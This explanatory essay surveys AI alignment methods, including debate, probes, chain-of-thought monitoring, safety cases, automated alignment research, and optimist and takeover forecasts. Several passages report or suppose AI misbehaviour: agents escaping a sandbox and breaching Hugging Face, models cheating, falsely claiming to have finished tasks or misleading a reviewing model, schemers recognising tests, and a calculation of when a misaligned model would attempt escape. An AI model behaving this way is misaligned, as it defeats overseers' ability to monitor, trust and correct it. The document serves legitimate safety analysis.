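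Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Suppose the profit depended on 10,000 rough estimates, and the attacker could tell that the total was too high but not which estimates were wrong. The attacker would have no specific error to show the judge, and the false report could win. Researchers call this the obfuscated-argument problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes new rules with guarantees that hold in the worst case and do not depend on a debater guessing its opponent's strategy. These guarantees apply to debaters that play the game well, and developers would still have to show that training produces such debaters.

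Experiments on debate have mostly given the debaters information that the judge lacked. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges answered 60 per cent of questions correctly without help and 88 per cent after a debate. For AI judges the figures were 48 and 76 per cent.

The harder case is a judge who has the information but lacks the skill to use it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that earlier experiments in mathematics, coding and logic found smaller gains from debate. Its own experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer, and with showing the judge only the answer. They found that debate helped. But they used problems with checkable answers, and people need debate most for work that nobody can check.

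*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded judges' beliefs before the debate, to separate its effect from what they already knew. Debate helped people but brought no comparable gain for weaker AI judges in most settings. In one comparison, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85 to 90.40 per cent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26 to 78.95 per cent. The evidence for both changes is weak, with p-values of 0.044 and 0.068, where 0.05 is the usual threshold. Still, companies need AI judges to do most of the grading, so debate would be of limited use if it helped only people.

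A debater can learn to exploit human judges' biases. As debaters become more capable, they get better at both finding real errors and exploiting these biases, and nobody yet knows which skill will improve faster.

### Interpretability

Interpretability is the study of the calculations inside a trained model. If overseers could see how a model arrived at its answers, they would depend less on judging the answers themselves. Shah and colleagues hope interpretability will expose models that only appear aligned and show whether a model's stated reasons match the calculation that produced its answer. They wrote in 2025 that it could not yet do either.

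Developers already use a more modest tool, the probe. It is a small program that reads a model's activations, the numbers that pass through the model as it works. Developers record activations while the model does something forbidden, such as helping with a cyberattack, and while it does ordinary work. They then train the probe to tell the two apart. They can do this without understanding the rest of the model, and the probe takes little compute to run.

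Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reported that existing probes for cyberattacks had trouble with inputs much longer than the ones they had trained on. New designs and more varied training examples reduced the problem, and the company used the findings in probes for Gemini. A probe can therefore fail when only the input length changes, and a more capable model might bring a deeper change, such as representing an attack in a way that none of the training examples resemble.

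A probe alone is also hard to rely on when attacks are rare. If one action in 100,000 is an attack, and a probe catches 95 per cent of attacks but also flags 1 per cent of harmless actions, then in ten million actions it would catch 95 of the 100 attacks and raise about 100,000 false alarms. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend layered monitoring, in which a monitor that needs little compute screens every action and passes doubtful cases to a more capable one that needs more.

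OpenAI has built a system of this kind, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The system uses probes first, then reviewer models that examine the monitored model's reasoning and tool use. Investigating agents can read the whole record and decide whether a person should intervene.

### Monitoring written reasoning

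One model can monitor another by reading the reasoning it writes before acting and looking for signs of bad intent. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended investing in this method alongside others, but warned that it might be fragile and would miss some misbehaviour. Pachocki explains that the method works because training gives a model no direct incentive to hide a bad plan in its reasoning if developers reward only the result, not the reasoning. Shah and colleagues warn against training a model on its monitor's verdicts, since the model might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up.

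OpenAI tested its layered system by replaying the records of the Hugging Face attack. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them. In the original incident, the agents breached Hugging Face more than 30 hours after escaping. The replay is weak evidence by itself, because OpenAI knew about the attack when it expanded the system. A real case followed in September, when a model in training exploited a network fault to reach the live internet. The system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Neither case shows how much the written reasoning contributed, and nobody can count the incidents the system missed.

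In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* still offered a reassuring outlook, presenting models' limited control over their reasoning as a safeguard. By September, Pachocki was writing that the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was diminishing. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* concluded from imperfect measures that reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

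Developers may be able to reverse part of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about the answer that follows. The training does not use a monitor's verdicts, so it avoids the danger that Shah and colleagues describe. It improved monitoring in all three test models whose reasoning had become less informative, and it helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models without that problem. The results do not show how well the method would work on the most capable models, where OpenAI expects the decline to continue.

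### Safety cases

No company relies on just one of these methods, so companies need a way to decide whether the methods they use are enough together. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. Shah and colleagues describe four kinds of safety case for a model that might be misaligned.

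| Kind of argument | Claim | Main evidence | How it could fail as capability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause severe harm even if it tried | Tests of dangerous abilities | The model acquires those abilities |
| Control | People would notice harmful actions and prevent the damage | Trials in which testers make a model misbehave on purpose | AI monitors may themselves be misaligned and fail to report |
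| Incentives | Training rewarded the intended goal, so the model pursues it | The training process | The model meets situations that training did not cover |
| Understanding | Analysis of the finished model shows that its outputs are safe | Interpretability | The model becomes too complex to analyse |

In 2025 Shah and colleagues thought the right argument for the safety of the models of the time was that they were unable to cause harm, but that this might soon stop being true. They considered a safety argument based on understanding a model's workings far off. The network that ARC more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, which suggests how far off such an argument is.

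For now, companies lean towards control. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and demands stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, but cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. OpenAI therefore isolates models from the live internet during frontier training and looks for gaps by having its strongest models try to break out.

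Control arguments depend on safeguards failing independently. Suppose each of two monitors misses one attack in 100. If their failures are unrelated, both will miss the same attack one time in 10,000. If the second monitor is a copy of the first, with the same blind spot, both will miss the same one in 100, and the copy adds no protection. A company that uses its best model to monitor other copies of that model has to show that its safeguards don't fail together in this way.

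### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, organises its alignment agenda around safety cases. Its alignment team published the agenda in May 2025 and said that no known technical safeguard was reliable for systems beyond AGI. The team sketches a safety case for a promising method, looks for the steps that nobody can yet justify, and turns them into self-contained problems for specialists who do not normally work on alignment, such as theoretical computer scientists. In July 2025 the institute and its partners announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for this research.

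The team began with debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by reporting false results. The argument for trusting this agent has four claims:

1. The agent has become good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The agent will stay honest while the company uses it.
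4. The work can tolerate some errors.

Obfuscated arguments matter for the second claim, because an agent could win debates with false claims whose flaws no opponent can locate. Better debate rules would help prevent this. The fourth claim depends on the job. If an agent reports 1,000 experiments and falsifies 1 per cent of them, colleagues who repeat the important experiments will probably catch the most important of the ten false results. The same error rate would be unacceptable if a single false report could lead the company to release a dangerous model.

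*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests only one prerequisite of this safety case, that debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal. The institute's method is valuable because it shows how much work remains after a result like that. But the institute does not train frontier models, so its work protects people only if companies adopt it.

### Whether the methods carry over

All these programmes assume that methods proven on one generation of models will work, with some changes, on the next. Shah and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that progress is approximately continuous. They do not expect large jumps in general capability without a large increase in computing power, research effort or data. Their argument allows for occasional surprises, as long as these are not too large, frequent or general.

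Large jumps have been rare in technologies that many people are working to improve. One improvement seldom transforms the whole technology, because other parts limit its effect or because it is only one of many improvements. AI has followed this pattern so far. Researchers who extrapolated across a tenfold increase in computing power predicted average scores on broad tests to within 20 percentage points, though an error of that size could still hide an important new ability. Scores on single tasks are less regular, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model's accuracy rose from chance level to more than 90 per cent in one step.

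A model's behaviour may change abruptly even if its ability grows smoothly. Suppose a misaligned model values a successful escape at nine points and loses one point if caught. Trying to escape is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 10 per cent. A model with a 9 per cent chance would behave perfectly in every test, but a slightly more capable successor with an 11 per cent chance would try to escape. The example assumes a model that already has the wrong goals and calculates carefully, but the second line of defence is meant for such models.

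Joe Carlsmith's *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* examines a related worry, that training gives a model strange drives that happen to earn rewards, and that these drives lead to disaster once the model is more powerful or meets unfamiliar inputs. Carlsmith does not accept that strange drives alone lead to disaster, because a model with them could still behave safely in every situation it actually meets. But testing weaker models cannot settle whether more powerful ones would behave safely, since they will meet different situations.

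The evidence on whether alignment methods carry over to more capable models is mixed. Training on human feedback, which Christiano helped to invent for much weaker models, became a key part of the first AI assistants. If Pachocki is right about Astra, newer methods have also improved alignment as capability rose. But *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reports that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and that nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes.

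Other researchers have varied the gap in ability between supervisor and model. *The Oversight Game* cites a 2024 study as showing that weak models can supervise stronger ones in some conditions, but not when the gap is too large. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues at MIT estimated that supervisors 400 Elo points weaker than the system they were overseeing would succeed in about 52 per cent of debates, but in only 10 per cent of cases where they had to find malicious code. These estimates come from simplified games, and no one knows how many Elo points will separate people from a superintelligence.

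An inability argument holds only until the model acquires the ability. Monitoring written reasoning has been dependable partly because models were poor at controlling what they wrote. OpenAI's change of outlook between March and November shows how quickly such an advantage can shrink. Debate and AI monitors have better prospects, because the supervisors can become more capable along with the models they supervise. Both still need a person or a trusted AI system to make the final judgement, and that judge may not improve at the same rate.

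An intelligence explosion would test the assumption most severely. Good speculated in 1959 that there might be "only a very short transition period" between no very good machine and many exceedingly good ones. Shah and colleagues quote him and reply that their assumption concerns progress relative to research effort, not calendar time. If automated researchers do ten years of work in one year, ten years of progress in that year is still continuous in their sense.

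That reply defends the definition but does less to help the people doing the testing. If progress reached the tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues' calculation, a company that spent ten weeks testing a new model would make about two years' worth of today's progress before the tests ended. Shah and colleagues accept that there may be very little time to react, and they expect AI systems to speed up safety work by doing much of it. The plan would then depend on AI systems that people can trust with safety research, when developers have had little time to check whether the methods that made those systems trustworthy still work.

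## Using AI to do alignment research

I. J. Good's optimism in 1965 depended on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to control it. The largest AI companies now have a similar plan. They expect AI to do much of the research that produces better AI, and they want it to do alignment research too, so that safety improves along with capability. They hope to start before the machine Good described is finished, using systems that people can still check.

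### From superalignment to the plans of 2026

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The team would then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up that system's work and align superintelligence step by step. To test its methods, it would deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether it could detect them. OpenAI promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then and aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years.

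The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 both leaders left, and OpenAI moved the work into its other research teams. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) quotes Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to the promised computing power. One said nobody had made clear how to calculate the 20 per cent. The team's end is weak evidence against the plan, because OpenAI never tried it with the resources it had promised.

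OpenAI kept pursuing the idea after the team ended. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the automated AI researcher the company is aiming for could also be an automated alignment researcher. The system proposed in 2023 was for alignment, while the new one is for AI research in general, so it would speed up both alignment research and the work that makes alignment urgent. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) says that safety research needs automation to keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

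OpenAI admits that it "cannot assume" safety will keep pace. Pachocki thinks researchers are unlikely to develop a satisfactory theory of how training generalises soon without help from more powerful AI. If he is right, getting that help means building the more powerful AI before anyone has the theory. Kahn sees a similar circularity in Pachocki's argument that OpenAI needs much smarter models to defend against the dangers of other AI.

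### How the plan would work

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a typical version of the plan. The paper uses "scheming" to mean covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

1. Developers build agents that can do empirical alignment work, such as running experiments and designing tests, and confirm that these agents are not scheming.
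2. The agents' results support a safety case for the next generation of agents, which then does more of the research for the generation after it.
3. Once agents outperform people at every relevant task, people hand over the main responsibility for the research.

At first, people choose the targets and judge what the results mean. Later, agents invent new ways to measure alignment and write more of the safety cases. People then act more like a funding body, deciding which work to fund and evaluating the results.

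Fallenstein and Soares wanted an agent to prove that its successor is safe, whereas this plan uses experimental evidence. It relies on each generation being only slightly more capable than the last, so that each can do the research its successor needs. It also needs a long run of correct judgements. If each safety case has a 95 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that ten in a row are right is only about 60 per cent. An early mistake could be worse than a late one, because a scheming agent would then be doing the research on its successors.

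### The automated researchers of August 2026

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the most direct test of the early stage, in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten alignment failures.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of keeping to the truth |
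| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request when someone disguises it |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given does not support |
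| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. It then used the method to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agents shared their results before trying again. They never saw the test questions, and the rules did not allow them to copy answers from a stronger model.

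The measure of success was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that goes from 60 to 80 out of 100 has closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares of the gap closed and takes the matching root. If a method closes 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average is 60 per cent but the geometric mean is zero. So an agent could not score well by fixing one version of a failure and neglecting another. They also rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

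The agents made progress on all ten failures, and their leading methods also improved results on an extra test for each failure that the agents had not been told about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and, for almost every failure, to conversations where an automated auditor tried to provoke the bad behaviour. But the methods did not eliminate the failures. In comparison runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23 to 29 per cent of the gap.

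Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each developing ideas for the same tests. The participants submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

This comparison favours the agents, because they could see their scores and try again, while the human researchers could not revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, against roughly four human ideas per failure. If scores differed only by luck, the best of 150 would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of four about one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct contest. The result is better evidence that agents can produce many useful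 methods cheaply. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding the chips it used for training, while the human researchers received $150 an hour.

Starting from a human idea did not help the agents either. In 30 runs that began with one, the agents did about as well as in 30 where they chose their own direction. People still made an essential contribution by building the tests. When agents worked towards a single test instead of several, their improvements did not generalise.

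A smaller experiment came closer to the plan's central step, in which a system helps align a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised that version's score on an automated audit to 65 per cent, using about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. But Sonnet 5 was optimising directly for this audit, which covered only the ten failures, so the two versions may differ much more in overall alignment.

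The most important word in the paper's title is "well-characterized", which Anthropic left out of the title of its announcement. Before the agents began, people had noticed each failure, defined it, and built and checked several tests for it, so the agents did not have to discover the failures or decide what would count as fixing them. In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later automated several rounds of attacking a model and retraining it. They cut the average success rate of one type of attack that they had left out of training from 86 to 31 per cent, but they too fixed the search procedure and the tests in advance.

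Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they warn that their methods may harm abilities they did not measure. They also expect harder failures to slow the work. An agent can complete at most 96 half-hour training runs in 48 hours, but it could not finish one experiment on a failure that appears only after three days of work. Feedback is easier to get in capability research, so alignment could fall behind capabilities even if it keeps improving.

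Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 records, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In eight cases an agent tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its plan. None of the 39 attempts produced a method that the paper reports as a success. However, the reviewer and the system that confirmed suspected cheating were also Claude Opus 4.8, so the count leaves out any form of cheating that model does not detect.

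### How sincere agents could mislead

Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI agents could produce a convincing safety case for a dangerous model even if they weren't trying to sabotage the research or deceive anyone.

Researchers cannot directly test a safety case's central claim, because nobody can safely give a model a real chance to seize control. They instead use honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and probes of a model's internal state, and then have to judge how well the results indicate the real danger. People are often bad at such judgements. Many nineteenth-century physicists accepted that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. That mistake did little harm before it was corrected, but a mistaken safety case could lead a company to release a misaligned model before anyone found the error.

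Training can also make errors harder to find. Suppose human reviewers catch most faulty calculations but few faulty assumptions. If developers reward agents for papers that reviewers approve, the agents will learn to calculate correctly but may keep making faulty assumptions. Agents also make mistakes that a reviewer would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test.

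Current models sometimes misreport their work when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. People could catch these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible, an advantage they would not have with an open research question.

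Even if every paper is correct, people can draw wrong conclusions from combining them. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new models are schemers, and each check passes every safe model but misses half the schemers. If there are ten checks and each one's misses are independent of the others', a schemer passes all ten one time in 1,024.

Now suppose all ten checks are tests that a model might recognise, and one schemer in ten always recognises them and behaves well. About 20 of the 200 schemers will then pass all ten. Measuring the checks one at a time would not reveal this, because each check can still miss half the schemers overall.

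| Checks a model has passed | Schemers that pass, out of 200 | Chance that a model that passes is a schemer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent checks | 0.2 | 1 in 4,100 |
| Ten checks with the same blind spot | 20 | 1 in 41 |
| A hundred checks with the same blind spot | 20 | 1 in 41 |
| Ten with the same blind spot, plus one without it | 10 | 1 in 81 |

Treating the ten checks as independent underestimates the risk a hundredfold. Adding ninety more checks with the same blind spot barely reduces the risk, while adding one check without it halves the risk.

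Human researchers share blind spots too, but copies of one model also share their training, and they can produce far more papers than people can examine. Checking every pair of papers for shared assumptions takes 45 comparisons for ten papers and nearly half a million for a thousand. An agent could select the most important papers, but people would have to trust its selection. Debate does not yet solve the problem. It helps a judge find a faulty step in an argument, but a safety case may rest on ten sound results that someone has wrongly counted as independent.

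This is a strong argument against relying on the amount of evidence, though Bowkis and colleagues have not measured how often such errors would occur or how much worse they would be than human errors. The August study does not contradict them. Chen and colleagues cite the Bowkis paper and chose failures with ready-made tests partly to avoid depending on human judgement.

### Conitzer's objection

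Conitzer thinks that fully automating alignment research is close to a contradiction in terms. If people build an automated alignment researcher and leave all later work to it, building that system is the last alignment work they do, and they will have no further chance to correct it if it is misaligned. He doubts that people can do this work well when they do not even have a clear idea of the situations they should worry about.

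One possible reply is that the first system need not be perfect, because a nearly aligned one might find and correct its own remaining faults. But it would have to recognise them as faults, and a system with slightly wrong goals may judge its successors by those same goals. People could keep correcting it instead, but then the research would no longer be fully automated.

Human approval may also become a formality. Conitzer compares the human's position to that of a judge deciding on bail after a computer has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges already tend to defer to fairly simple programs, people will find it much harder to reject a superhuman system's argument that its even more capable successor is safe. He still thinks getting some help from AI is a good idea, and he considers automated alignment better than nothing if companies are going to start recursive self-improvement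 anyway.

### Automating part of the work

The case for partial automation is stronger because alignment research includes very different kinds of work. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes running experiments, conceptual work on what alignment should mean and how to measure it, and making particular systems more aligned. He expects AI to be best suited to running experiments, and he counts designing tests as conceptual work. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) similarly proposes giving AI tasks whose results anyone can check with a number. People could then delegate these tasks even to a system they did not trust, and spend their own time deciding which dangers to study and which numbers matter.

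Companies now work roughly this way. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and that very little of what its coding agents write is high-level planning. The August study supports the same division of labour, because people supplied the tests and agents searched for methods. Partial automation therefore answers Conitzer's objection as long as people have the time and understanding to make the remaining judgements.

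Alignment research may not keep pace with capability research even if AI does much of it. If AI could do 70 per cent of alignment research and 95 per cent of capability research almost instantly, and people did the rest as slowly as before, alignment research would become about three times as fast and capability research 20 times as fast. These percentages are invented, but AI could plausibly do a larger share of capability research, because capability researchers can more often score their results automatically. According to thezvi's *AI #193*, Anthropic now warns in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

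### What would show that alignment can keep pace

A convincing demonstration would have to start without a list of known failures. Automated researchers could examine a new model and predict, with probabilities, how it will fail, and independent testers could then check those predictions. Chen and colleagues propose training a system to make such forecasts, using the failures of earlier model generations as practice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, with help from agents, try to find them. They also suggest giving agents the records of completed research projects too recent to be in their training data, and comparing the agents' work with what the human researchers did.

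The automated researchers would have to succeed over several generations of models, and their fixes would have to survive later capability training. Their work would also have to speed up along with capability research, or the next generation would arrive before they had finished checking the last one.

No published study comes close to this. The August study shows that agents can quickly reduce failures that people have already found and learned to measure. A harder test is to find a serious failure that nobody has described, in a model more capable than the agents, before anyone relies on that model for the next round of safety research.

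## What outcome each side expects

Singularity optimists and alignment researchers often hope for the same future, in which machines do most of the work and doctors can cure most diseases. They disagree about how likely that future is and what people have to do to reach it.

### Altman's and Amodei's essays

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the takeoff towards superintelligence had already started and was so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He expects intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s. AI would speed up AI research, and robots would build more robots, chip factories and data centres, until intelligence cost little more than the electricity needed to produce it. Classes of jobs would disappear, but he thinks the world would grow rich so quickly that people could consider policies they never could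 before, and that they would find new things to do. Most people would live much as they do now, and some would connect their brains to computers.

Altman is confident that the singularity will feel gentle because, he argues, exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, so living through it will be "impressive but manageable". This holds for an ordinary exponential, where every doubling takes the same time, but he also imagines AI doing a decade's research in a year, or even a month. If doublings shorten like that, the growth rate itself rises each year. His historical comparisons also involve slow change. He mentions how jobs changed after the industrial revolution, which took generations, and a farmer from a thousand years ago who would think modern jobs were fake.

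Altman plans to solve alignment, then make superintelligence cheap and spread it widely. He does not claim that the good outcome will come by default. thezvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, complains that Altman's essay tries to reassure readers when things will not be fine by default. That is fair about the tone, since the essay gives alignment one item in a short list and proposes no method. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Altman was already thinking about what comes after superintelligence. Yet in a later interview, quoted in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he said he got nervous when he heard that people thought they had solved alignment well enough to continue training. He also asked whose values AI should follow if different parts of humanity disagree. His essay had defined alignment by what people "collectively really want", which assumes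 an answer to that question.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made more detailed predictions in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He assumes AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks and runs as millions of copies, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He doubts that even such AI would transform the world in days, because cells take time to grow, some data do not exist, chaotic systems stay unpredictable, and laws and habits change slowly. He therefore asks how much extra intelligence would help in each field while these limits remain.

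Amodei's main example is biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some discoveries also come long after they became possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. Amodei therefore guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often and fit the next 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10. He very much doubts that AI could fit a century's progress into one year, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

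Amodei expects this to end nearly all natural infectious disease, prevent or cure most cancer and mental illness, and double the human lifespan to about 150. The lifespan prediction is the weakest. He calls it "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, but he acknowledges that much of that gain came from preventing early deaths, mostly in childhood. If half of a population dies at 5 and half at 75, the average lifespan is 40. If the children also live to 75, the average rises to 75, but the maximum stays the same. Reaching 150 would require slowing ageing.

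Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), starts from the same country of geniuses but asks what a national security adviser would fear from it. Its goals might be hostile. It might obey terrorists, or a dictator or company that wanted to rule the world. Even a peaceful one might put huge numbers of people out of work, or invent things that destabilised society unexpectedly. The two essays are consistent, because the earlier one describes a world in which "everything goes right". Amodei thinks humanity's odds are good if people act decisively and carefully, whereas singularity optimists think modest care is enough. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, holds a view similar to Amodei's. Common Dreams reports that he strongly believes a good future is possible, but thinks it probably requires the whole industry to leave its "default path".

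### Kurzweil on alignment research

Kurzweil takes alignment research more seriously than his reputation suggests. In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, an article adapted from *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) calls eliciting latent knowledge a promising line of research. This is ARC's problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. He accepts that people will not fully understand most of a superintelligence's decisions, even if it explains them. He also worries that an arms race between military powers would lead them to neglect alignment.

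He puts more of his hope in markets and institutions. He expects superintelligence to reflect human values because people build AI to solve real problems and each step towards superintelligence has to win acceptance in the market. Social media feeds are a good counterexample. They won that acceptance easily, but Altman's essay describes them as misaligned AI because they keep people scrolling at the expense of what those people want in the long term.

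Kurzweil also recalls that when he was growing up, most people around him thought nuclear war was almost inevitable, but humanity has avoided it. This shows that people can restrain themselves, though the comparison with AI is limited because a nuclear weapon has no goals and cannot design its own successor. He concludes that people should be "cautiously optimistic".

### The merger argument

Kurzweil has another reason for hope, which is that people will not have to compete with superintelligence if they become part of it. According to a review from the Cato Institute, he uses "singularity" as a metaphor for this merger of human and artificial intelligence. As an argument for expecting a good outcome, it needs four premises:

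1. Brain interfaces arrive in time.
2. They carry enough information to join a person and a machine into one mind.
3. The person keeps control of that mind.
4. The resulting mind is still the same person.

Kurzweil expects brain-computer interfaces to start adding to people's thinking in the 2030s, and thinking to be largely nonbiological by the end of that decade. Altman says high-bandwidth interfaces might follow a breakthrough in materials around 2035. But if superintelligence arrives on the dates that Lifland and colleagues give, people would have to live alongside it for years before they could merge with it.

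AI might shorten the wait by speeding up neuroscience, but surgeons would still have to test implants in living people. Even Amodei, who expects about a century of progress in neuroscience within ten years, thinks copying a mind into software will probably take longer than that. An interface should be easier to build than a copied mind, so Kurzweil's date is still possible. But if superintelligence designs the interfaces, people have to trust it before they let it into their brains. The merger would then depend on alignment and could not replace it. The first premise is much more plausible if Erdil is right that full automation will take until about 2040.

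Current brain-computer interfaces mostly restore lost abilities. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported an implant that let a woman who could no longer speak clearly produce 62 words a minute by trying to talk, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. The brain itself may also limit how fast people can express information. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that human behaviour, from typing to solving puzzles, expresses only about 10 bits a second. At that rate, expressing a million bits, roughly the text of a novel, takes about 28 hours, while a computer can send them in a fraction of a second. Kurzweil hopes to avoid this bottleneck by connecting computers directly to the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, so that they work like additional layers of it, but nobody has built such an interface.

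The third premise is harder to defend, partly because of Kurzweil's own forecast. He expects the nonbiological part of a person's thinking to grow exponentially while the biological part stays the same. If the two were equal in 2035 and the machine part doubled every year, by 2045 it would be 1,024 times as large, and the brain would do less than 0.1 per cent of the thinking. A small part can still control a large one, as a thermostat controls a boiler, but this brain would have to approve plans it could not follow, and the machine part would supply both the plans and the reasons for them. A merged person might simply feel convinced by those reasons, whereas Conitzer's judge, who sees a computer's "high-risk" label, can at least set it aside and look at the defendant.

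Merging with AI would create the problem of scalable oversight within one person, whose biological brain would have to oversee the more capable nonbiological systems it thinks with. Kurzweil asks where human decisions will be made when people's thoughts mostly use such systems. He leaves the question open and says that people should not rely on an unstable distinction between humans and AI, and should concentrate on making AI safe and aligned. That advice is sensible, but it means the merger cannot be the reason to expect aligned AI.

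The philosopher Susan Schneider challenges the fourth premise. In a passage that Fortune quotes, she argues that even if microchips could support consciousness, someone who changes too much may not be the same person, so people who enhance themselves might unknowingly end their own lives. Suppose each upgrade preserves 95 per cent of someone's memories, attachments and ways of thinking. Few people would call a single upgrade death, but if the losses compound, about 36 per cent of the original remains after 20 upgrades, and less than 8 per cent after 50.

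Kurzweil, who advises a brain-interface company, replies in effect that expanding how they think is what defines humans. But Schneider asks whether a particular person survives, and Kurzweil's reply might show only that the enhanced being is still human. Derek Parfit offers a better reply with his argument that what matters in survival is psychological connection, which comes in degrees. An 80-year-old may share little with the child she once was, yet hardly anyone thinks the child died. On this view, slow enhancement could resemble growing up, while a sudden millionfold enhancement would be closer to replacement. The new minds might still live well, but that would be little comfort to someone who had hoped to survive.

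### Takeover

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes the bleakest forecast. Soares told Mounk that if anyone builds AI better than the best human at every mental task, everyone on the planet will most likely die. Their reasoning follows the argument for loss of control. They expect people to die because the superintelligence would have its own uses for the resources humans need to live.

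Amodei agrees that a country of AI geniuses would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. Even without bodies, it could take control of existing machines or speed up the design of robots. But he denies that training must make AI choose this. He thinks the usual theory wrongly assumes a system with one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models absorb many humanlike characters from their training text, and he says later training seems mostly to select among these.

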